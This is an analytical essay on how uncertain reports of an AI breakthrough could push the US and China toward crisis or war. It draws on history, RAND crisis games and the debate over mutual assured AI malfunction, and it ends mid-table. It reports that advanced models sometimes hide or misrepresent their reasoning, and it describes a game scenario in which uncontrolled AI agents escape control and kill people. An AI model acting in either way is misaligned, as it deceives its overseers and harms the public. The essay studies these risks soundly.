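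Released models are also becoming a poorer guide to what AI companies have built. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for more than 150 years. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had said in August that it did not plan to release an internal model called "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than its best model at the time.

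Mills adds that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal. This might prevent some misuse, but foreign governments would then have to guess at the capabilities they most want to know about. The developers might have to guess too, because Mills's sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it.

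*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials already worry privately about a closed American model that they cannot obtain and that might become a cyber weapon. Arnold thinks China can nevertheless spy more easily than the United States can, because American laboratories have weak security and work in an open society. Chinese developers publish many of their models, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. If that is right, American officials will have to rely on rumours more than Chinese officials do.

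A model's abilities do not always reveal who made it. In August 2026, a powerful model called Ox Alpha appeared, and no developer would admit to building it (Euronews' *Ox Alpha* (2026)). A commercial mystery like this does little harm, but if an unclaimed model appeared during a crisis, each government might suspect the other of building it.

### Who exaggerates and who conceals

AI companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate, because the prospect of a breakthrough attracts investors. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while it is ahead of a nervous rival, but he admits that the government has little influence over what people believe, because companies and individuals seeking investment promote AI much more loudly.

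In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might eventually see GPT-6 Astra as the start of AGI (Axios, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Chinese companies talk in similar terms. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". These claims could be sincere and even true, but a foreign analyst can learn little from a claim that a company would probably make anyway. If companies announced that they were close to self-improvement 80 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it was not, an announcement should raise a 2 percent belief to only 2.6 percent.

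The vocabulary is also confusing. In September President Trump began using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)). If a translated message said that the Americans had put super intelligence into their submarines, the term might now mean anything from a chatbot to a decisive weapon.

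Political campaigns can add to the unreliable information. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cites a *Wired* investigation into an American group that promoted AI and stoked fear of China. The group has links to a political fund that received money from Brockman and other technology investors. People's Daily Online belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and has reason to portray American fears as manufactured, but the investigation it cites was American.

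Arnold expects that a government close to superintelligence would understate its progress to avoid sabotage, perhaps by spreading disinformation written with the help of AI. If the other side discovered the deception, it would probably assume the worst about everything else. A government that was far behind would also say so, so rivals could learn almost nothing from a claim of slow progress.

A government may hear boasts from a rival country's companies and reassurance from that country's officials, and have good reason to discount both. The obvious way to find out more is to spy, but a spy who copies files to see how far a laboratory has got looks just like one who is stealing its technology. Arnold warns that discovering either could make a crisis worse.

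### How AI could affect leaders' own judgement

Officials need time to check whether a second report of a breakthrough confirms the first or only repeats it. The national security specialists whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI will shorten the time leaders have to make decisions. If a government needs three days to trace a report to its source, but its military plans assume a response within hours, it will have to act before it has checked the report.

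AI could also make leaders too confident. Pruet and colleagues note that a clearer view of an enemy can encourage adventurism by convincing a government it will win. They call AI's effect on human cognition, perception and trust central to the subject but treat it as outside their paper's scope, so they give little evidence about how leaders would behave.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps raises a related worry that governments might treat an AI system's answers as neutral truth, letting a rare error pass unnoticed through several stages of a decision. If two agencies gave the same intercepted messages to the same model, both might get the same wrong answer, and their leaders might take the agreement as independent confirmation. AI could also help officials trace where a report came from, if they thought to ask.

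### Whether speed or slowness is the danger

Kreps and Brundage respond to this uncertainty in opposite ways. Kreps thinks the main danger is the "pre-AGI zone", the period in which states expect something transformative but cannot tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances states have to miscalculate. She therefore argues that faster progress could make the world more stable if rivals can monitor it. They would need to see test results, the size of computing clusters and some disclosures about models, but not each other's code.

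She also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use a good enough forecasting system to predict how its rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions might backfire. If rival governments ran these forecasts on their own systems but used common assumptions and formats, they might reach similar expectations. She concedes that a state might lose out by opening up while another stayed secret, and that China might prefer secrecy.

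Brundage sees speed as the problem. The Cold War powers had decades to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and set up contacts between their armed forces, whereas AI might transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to one another too quickly for people to stop the escalation, much as trading programs caused a sudden stock market crash in 2010. He sees companies already hurrying, with outside testing of new models taking days or weeks in 2025, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

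To separate the two arguments, suppose the ambiguous period lasts 24 months, with a 1 percent chance of a serious crisis each month.

| Scenario | Months | Risk per month | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 24 | 1 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Twice as fast, same monthly risk | 12 | 1 percent | 11.4 percent |
| Twice as fast, double the monthly risk | 12 | 2 percent | 21.5 percent |
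| Same speed, but openness halves the monthly risk | 24 | 0.5 percent | 11.3 percent |

Speed lowers the total risk only if it shortens the dangerous period by more than it raises the risk in each month. Openness can lower the risk as much without a rush, so Kreps's argument for openness seems stronger than her argument for speed.

She also assumed that AGI would take 15 to 30 years, and a murky period that long would be alarming. After the progress of 2026, Brundage's forecast of a few years looks more accurate, so a faster race would shorten the wait by much less. It is also doubtful that the murky period would end when AGI arrived, since Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra suggests that people may only agree on the date afterwards.

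Kreps needs speed and openness together, and the editors of the collection ask whether competition makes openness less likely. So far it seems to, judging by Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment and its decision to keep Model 2 internal. (Openness can also have drawbacks where rivals have no agreement, as the race models showed.)

### Reasons to expect calm

Leaders may dismiss the rumour as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect. A government that initially put the probability at 0.1 percent would need three independent reports of the quality described above to pass the 30 percent threshold. Some of the people best placed to advise China's government may be sceptical too, since jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

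Leaders' doubts about AI provide only fragile protection against war. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision makers are torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Pruet and colleagues suggest that the resulting inaction may have created a period of false stability. A public demonstration could change many leaders' beliefs in a single day, and a rumour they would have ignored the week before might then be enough to lead to war.

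Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. In the worked example, a government that is 57 percent sure the breakthrough is real still has a 43 percent chance of attacking for nothing. Suppose it could settle the question by waiting a month, and then attack only if the breakthrough was real. Waiting would be better than attacking at once unless a real breakthrough had more than about a one-in-three chance of becoming unstoppable during that month.

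Some theory supports this calmer view. *Peaceful Uncertainty* studies states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems can still cause war, but that models in which states know these shifts in advance predict too many wars. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues more generally that the conditions said to explain a war must also exist between states that never fight. For example, the United States and China have been unable to see inside each other's AI laboratories for years, and they have not gone to war over it.

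Mueller likewise expects unpredictability to be a smaller problem than it sounds, because leaders tend to avoid risks that they know are large. This is reassuring as long as waiting looks safer than attacking. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state is less likely to strike if it thinks it has time to respond, and that preventive war becomes attractive when it fears an opponent is about to gain an advantage. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side thinks the other suspects it of being close to a breakthrough, expects an attack, and decides to attack first. A weak report that a rival will finish within days could therefore be more dangerous than a much stronger report that it will finish within two years.

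## Past alarms about a rival's breakthrough, and results from crisis games

Nobody knows how a government would respond to a report that its rival was about to win the AI race. But governments have feared a rival's secret weapon before, and in the older cases historians can compare what leaders believed with what the rival had.

### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom. Within months, physicists in several countries realised that this might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the United States, knew how good the German physicists were and feared that they would build one first. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. The letter contained little evidence. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a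 senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

Szilard was right that Germany had begun to look into building a bomb. But in 1942 the German army concluded that no bomb would be ready in time to affect the war. The scientists carried on with a small reactor project that never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Also in 1942, the United States started the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

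The Allies also attacked the German programme directly, which could not start a war because they were already fighting Germany. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs blew up equipment at Vemork, the plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactor experiments. American bombers hit the plant that November, and early in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying some of the remaining heavy water, killing Norwegian civilians on board.

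In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. This removed the original reason for the Manhattan Project, but work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds at that point. The United States tested its bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered and dropped two on Japan the next month.

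American secrecy also caused alarm. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the two countries were working on a bomb. He was right, and Soviet spies were reporting the same thing. The Soviet Union restarted its atomic research within a year. An AI company that stops publishing, or keeps its best models internal, might give its rivals a similar clue.

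### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence analysts had seen very few missiles, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union could build if it tried hard.

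| Date of American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers | Period it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | 500 | 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | Autumn 1961 |
| Actual number | About 4 | 1961 |

American U-2 spy planes had found no large missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles might have been elsewhere. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

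Better evidence ended the alarm. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960 and covered far more of it than the U-2 had. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, passed documents about the missile forces to Britain and the United States. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was well ahead.

By then the United States had sped up its missile programmes and agreed to station missiles in Italy and Turkey. Kennedy still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after he knew that the United States was ahead. Historians generally count the missiles in Turkey, and the exposure of Soviet weakness, among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. The false alarm therefore helped to bring about the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, though it did not start a war.

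In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, White House aide Carl Kaysen worked out a plan for a small surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear forces. It looked feasible because the Soviet Union had turned out to have so few missiles. Kennedy never used the plan, but it is a reason to doubt that better information about a rival always makes an attack less likely.

### The Soviet war scare of 1983

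In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. Soviet intelligence then began Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, to detect the preparations early. Officers in Western capitals had to count lighted windows in defence ministries at night and watch blood banks, since a government planning a war might stock up on blood.

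Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe in the threat. They reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the details as independent confirmation of what it already suspected.

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The announcement is probably the closest historical parallel to a rumour about superintelligence, because the technology did not exist but would have taken away the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack if it had worked. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, accused the United States of trying to disarm his country.

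The Soviet Union did not attack. Some of its leading scientists advised that decoys and extra missiles could defeat a shield for much less than the shield would cost, and even optimists thought the Americans would need many years to build one. The Soviet government worked on countermeasures and on its own lasers, and its objections to the American programme helped to prevent a far-reaching disarmament deal in 1986. The United States had spent about $30 billion by the time it gave up on the shield in space in 1993. A government that thought its rival was months from superintelligence would not have a decade to find out whether the technology worked.

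Two incidents that autumn were more immediately dangerous. On 26 September a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. In November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level. The exercise ended on schedule a few days later.

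Historians disagree about how close this came to war. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without knowing it, and the historian Nate Jones, who has published many of the documents, also takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of the Soviet Union's allies, argued in 2020 that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise and that the war scare was largely a myth. Some of the most important Soviet records are still closed. There seems to be good evidence that Soviet leaders were anxious and that some of their forces went on alert, but only weak evidence that anyone in Moscow was about to order an attack.

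### Iraq in 2003

The American and British governments went to war in 2003 over weapons that Iraq did not have. American intelligence agencies had concluded in October 2002 that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case for biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described laboratories mounted on lorries. German intelligence would not let American officers question him. American analysts thought other sources supported his story, although their own agencies had already labelled one of them a fabricator.

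The nuclear evidence was no better. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium, but experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for ordinary rockets. Documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could let third parties produce large-scale deception and propaganda, so future forgeries may be harder to spot than these.

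United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A search that finds nothing should weaken a suspicion, but American officials took the lack of weapons as evidence that Iraq was hiding them. This was plausible because Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s. Its president, Saddam Hussein, also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpiles in 1991.

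Debs and Monteiro use Iraq as the main example for their theory that a state may attack over a programme that does not exist. The case fits well, though the Bush administration also had other motives, including a wish to remove Saddam and fear of terrorism after September 2001. Nothing stopped this alarm from leading to war, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons, its army was badly weakened, and the attackers expected a quick victory.

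### Three alarms about AI

Reuters reported on 22 November 2023 that some OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board in a letter about a discovery that might threaten humanity. The board had just dismissed and reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters linked the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge reported that the board never received one.

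The rumour had a real advance behind it. OpenAI had been working on its reasoning model o1, which it released in September 2024. The model was much better at mathematics than earlier ones, but it was neither AGI nor a threat to humanity. People speculated about Q* online for weeks, but no government is known to have acted on the rumour.

DeepSeek's R1 caused a much larger reaction in January 2025. The Chinese company released the model on 20 January, and a week later shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell by 17 percent in a day, reducing its market value by about $590 billion. Investors had concluded that if a Chinese company could nearly match the best American models for a few million dollars, developers would need far fewer expensive chips. But the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and excluded earlier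 research and the cost of buying the chips.

DeepSeek had also published that figure in December, a month before the crash, so investors seem to have reacted more to a sudden burst of attention than to new information. Nvidia's shares recovered about half of the loss the next day and reached a record high within six months.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices because they worried about their data. In April the American government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it relented within months. The large American technology companies kept increasing their spending on data centres.

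In April 2026, Anthropic raised the alarm about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was so much better at hacking than its predecessors that only selected organisations would get access, to find and repair flaws in their own software. A sceptic could reasonably have taken this for marketing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding them.

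A seven-month lead is long when the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, but it is far from decisive. Even on the old trend, everyone else would have caught up by about November. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards against misuse. The alarm was correct about the direction of progress, since by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder test network than any Mythos Preview had beaten in the spring.

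None of the three alarms led to a military response. Investors were the quickest to react and to change their minds. Companies either hurried, as OpenAI did after R1, or held a model back for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Governments were slower and relied on export rules, app bans and better computer security.

That is only limited reassurance, because nobody in power is known to have believed that Q*, R1 or Mythos Preview would let its owner dominate the world. Outsiders could also check two of the claims quite soon, because DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside organisations. Three cases are also a very small sample. If each alarm had carried a 20 percent chance of a military response, there would still have been about a 50 percent chance that none of the three led to one.

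### Crisis games about AI

Researchers have used role-play to study what might happen if leaders believed in a decisive lead. RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which 10 to 16 people act as the American president's national security advisers and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The group receives a briefing about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discusses what to recommend, and then gets an update in which the crisis has usually worsened. Each exercise is easy to repeat because it takes two hours and the players need no preparation. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

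The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to a breakthrough rumour. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. The players first heard from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had already crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI.

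The players disagreed about what to do because they held different beliefs about the technology. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI while destabilizing relations with China. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This is roughly what formal models of the race predict.

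Many of the players' suggestions would have sped up the race. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and some wanted to give American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also realised they had to judge whether the technical claims in both reports were true, and wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. But the aggressive options would have bypassed the government's normal procedures, and officials would need some of those procedures to check whether a report was wrong.

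*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a different RAND scenario. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack took over vehicles, drones and parts of the water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But if an AI system had escaped control, they thought they would need China's help at once to stop it from spreading, and they saw no way to get that help while mobilising against China.

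A week later in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had assumed China was responsible and mobilised would have spent that week threatening the country whose help it needed most. The players also said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, so the pressure to respond would be greatest when they had the least information. The safest options they found, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense whoever was to blame.

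The board game Intelligence Rising covers a longer period, with teams playing governments and technology companies as AI develops. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a race usually emerges between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it lower priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers say they have grown more worried about this over time. They have also found that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI development without stopping it, and make the situation less stable. This supports doubts about what a blockade of Taiwan would achieve.

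### How well role-play predicts what leaders do

Role-play can predict decisions better than experts do. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green took six real conflicts and asked different groups to predict how each had ended. People who acted out the conflict were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for game theorists and 28 percent for people who read a description and guessed. This is encouraging, but the players chose from a short list of outcomes, and the conflicts were fairly ordinary disputes, none of them a nuclear crisis.

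The record on nuclear crises is mixed. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied American war games from the Cold War and found that experienced officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. But Proud Prophet, a large exercise the Pentagon ran in June 1983, ended in an all-out nuclear exchange with half a billion dead, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. The real crisis that November ended with no shots fired.

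Games may exaggerate the risk of war because players want something to happen. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, games have a strong bias towards action that is contrary to reality, are run only a few times, and vary too many things at once. Players who recommend a strike don't have to live with the results, as a president who ordered one would. Some games have used AI systems as players, which allows far more runs, but League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why such players escalate.

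Who plays also matters. Of the 50 people in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were mostly analysts at RAND. In the third run, only one of the 12 players had worked in government. Senior officials might be more cautious than analysts, or more used to thinking of force as an option. RAND has varied its players widely across the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a game about a virus designed with AI, which had 119 participants in total.

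Games about China have a further problem if Americans play the Chinese side. NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared a human team of American leaders with an AI team. The human team sent aggressive signals early on, for example by escorting ships through a Chinese blockade, while the AI team was more cautious. The Chinese side decided to invade Taiwan in both versions. NSI admits that Americans played its Chinese side and may have assumed that Chinese leaders think as they do.

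When Chinese and American participants play crisis games against each other, they can misread one another badly. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a private simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An all-American game would probably have missed this, because both sides would have understood the signal the same way.

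Girven says the RAND exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction, and that seems the right way to read them. They cannot give the probability of a war, but it is useful to know that experienced people who read the same report recommended opposite policies, depending on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage.

### More races than wars

Alarms about a rival's breakthrough have more often sped up races than started wars. Fear of a German bomb led to the American one, and American secrecy then helped lead to the Soviet one. Fear of a missile gap led the United States to build hundreds of missiles it might not otherwise have built, and the release of R1 made OpenAI hurry. Of these alarms, only the one about Iraq led to a new war, and Iraq was the only accused country that could not have retaliated on a scale close to that of the attack.

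These cases are famous, so they are a poor sample of all alarms. Intelligence services must have dismissed many false reports that never became public, which would make the typical alarm less dangerous than the ones here. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because an alarm that led to a large nuclear war might have left no historians to record it. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars because they feared a rival's decisive advantage, and Israel has bombed reactors for a similar reason.

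The older alarms mostly left time for better evidence to arrive. American intelligence took about four years to correct its estimates of Soviet missiles, and it learned that Germany had no bomb about five years after Einstein's letter. In both cases the United States spent those years building weapons and kept building them after it learned the truth.

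## Deterrence, restraint and reassurance between rivals

Fear of a rival's breakthrough has usually made states hurry, but it might hold them back if each knew that its rivals would wreck any attempt to win outright. *Superintelligence Strategy* bases a form of deterrence on this idea and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

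### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that builds superintelligence may dominate all others if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may suffer if it loses control. Its rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait, and the threat of sabotage deters the state from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and to damage. It can continue without a treaty as long as states understand the position they are in.

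The possible responses range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and attacks on targets unrelated to AI. With each step, a state warns its rival that worse may follow. The proposal also includes agreements to keep the standoff stable. States would build data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They would also accept inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

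MAIM can keep the peace only if four things are true:

- Rivals can see a bid for dominance coming.
- They can disable it.
- The state making the bid believes they will.
- The sabotage does not grow into a wider war.

### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no moment as clear to a rival government as seeing missiles in the air. A developer can make many small improvements, none alarming enough to justify an attack. For example, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of research tasks between March and October 2026, but it would be hard to identify a month in which a rival should have objected.

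Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at AI research that runs without people, with thousands of AI systems designing their own successors. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this is the latest point at which the line could be drawn. If the remaining steps to superintelligence took days or weeks, a rival would have no time to respond.

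Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections give months to years. They also argue that a threshold does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid.

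That example works because both governments would notice a nationwide blackout. Automated research would happen inside a data centre, and Arnold argues that outsiders can easily misread what goes on there. A vague line gives neither side much guidance if one can't see whether the other has crossed it.

MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this, it would have to threaten something it could already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. Most governments would see that as blackmail and resist it.

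### Whether sabotage would stop a project

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published an early critique of MAIM in March 2025. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

MIRI doubts that cyberattacks would do much better. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it might have reached. If sabotage shut down 11 percent of a rival's chips and research slowed in proportion, a project with 12 months left would need 13.5 months. If it lost half its chips, it would need 24. In the crisis games MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each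 other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either.

AI may have made sabotage easier since then, given that OpenAI's models broke into a hardened network in late 2026. But the same models could help defenders find intruders.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on despite the threat, but they think the threat would still slow it down by forcing it to spend money on protection instead of research. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that fortified its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions.

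But a developer can have innocent reasons for better security. Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026 partly to protect its next model from thieves, and a foreign government could have mistaken this for an attempt to make its project immune to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security good enough to stop terrorists but not the most capable states, arguing that a higher standard would be unrealistic and provocative. One defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts the theft of a model as a mild form of sabotage because it narrows the capability gap. This approach would require American companies to leave their best models within reach of Chinese spies, which few American politicians would defend in public.

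### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that a state loses about as much by obeying the threat as by ignoring it, because it ends up without a project whether it stops or its rival sabotages the work.

Suppose a state can spend 10 on a project that would win a prize worth 100. Even if a rival's sabotage had an 80 percent chance of ending the project, going ahead would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the state would continue. Sabotage alone would deter the state only if it worked more than 90 percent of the time. But if the rival also did 50 worth of damage to something else the state values whenever its sabotage succeeded, going ahead would be worth 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −30, and the state would stop. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably need this kind of punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war than sabotage alone. It acknowledges that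 a cautious government might give up even without the punishment if failure looked likely enough.

The state making the threat also has to consider how its target would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation. If American officials expected that, they would dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Most governments also regard training an AI system as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand the stakes. They regard sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance.

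A state that is losing the race may be more willing to attack than this suggests. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The leader could not deter it by threatening to sabotage its AI projects in return, since those are worth less than the leader's own, and would have to threaten something bigger.

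The critics' most serious worry is that the policy would speed up the race it was meant to prevent. A state close to superintelligence would have a strong reason to finish before its rivals struck, because the finished system might protect it from them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected each side to watch the other with near paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are probably right that states will spy on their rivals' AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, since intelligence services already do similar things. But that doesn't mean a government should announce sabotage as its policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns that "rumors alone can spark fears" of a reckless bid, and if a government had declared a policy of sabotage,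 officials who heard such a rumour would be under pressure to carry out the threat to keep their credibility.

### Riding out a rival's success

A government could instead prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States do this rather than try to win or slow the race. It would make its AI industry hard to knock out and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival might develop. They take the idea from the Cold War, when developments such as secure second-strike forces made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

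The strategy makes it less urgent to act on a rumour. In the earlier example of a possible secret programme, the suspicious state attacked once it thought the programme was more than 30 percent likely to exist. If better defences halved the harm that a completed programme could do, the threshold would rise to 60 percent. Two independent reports, which raised the probability to 57 percent, would no longer be enough to start a war.

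Mazarr proposes something similar in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering on the other, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, which would leave time to adapt.

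That expectation is also the weak point of both plans. Defences take years to build, and an intelligence explosion might produce a weapon that nobody had prepared for. Investing to keep up is also hard to distinguish from racing. Still, the preparations would be useful no matter who finished first. According to RAND, resilience matters more as AI accidents become more severe and spread more easily through infrastructure and supply chains. In the worst futures, a country's survival might depend on it.

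### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI development into three groups.

| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
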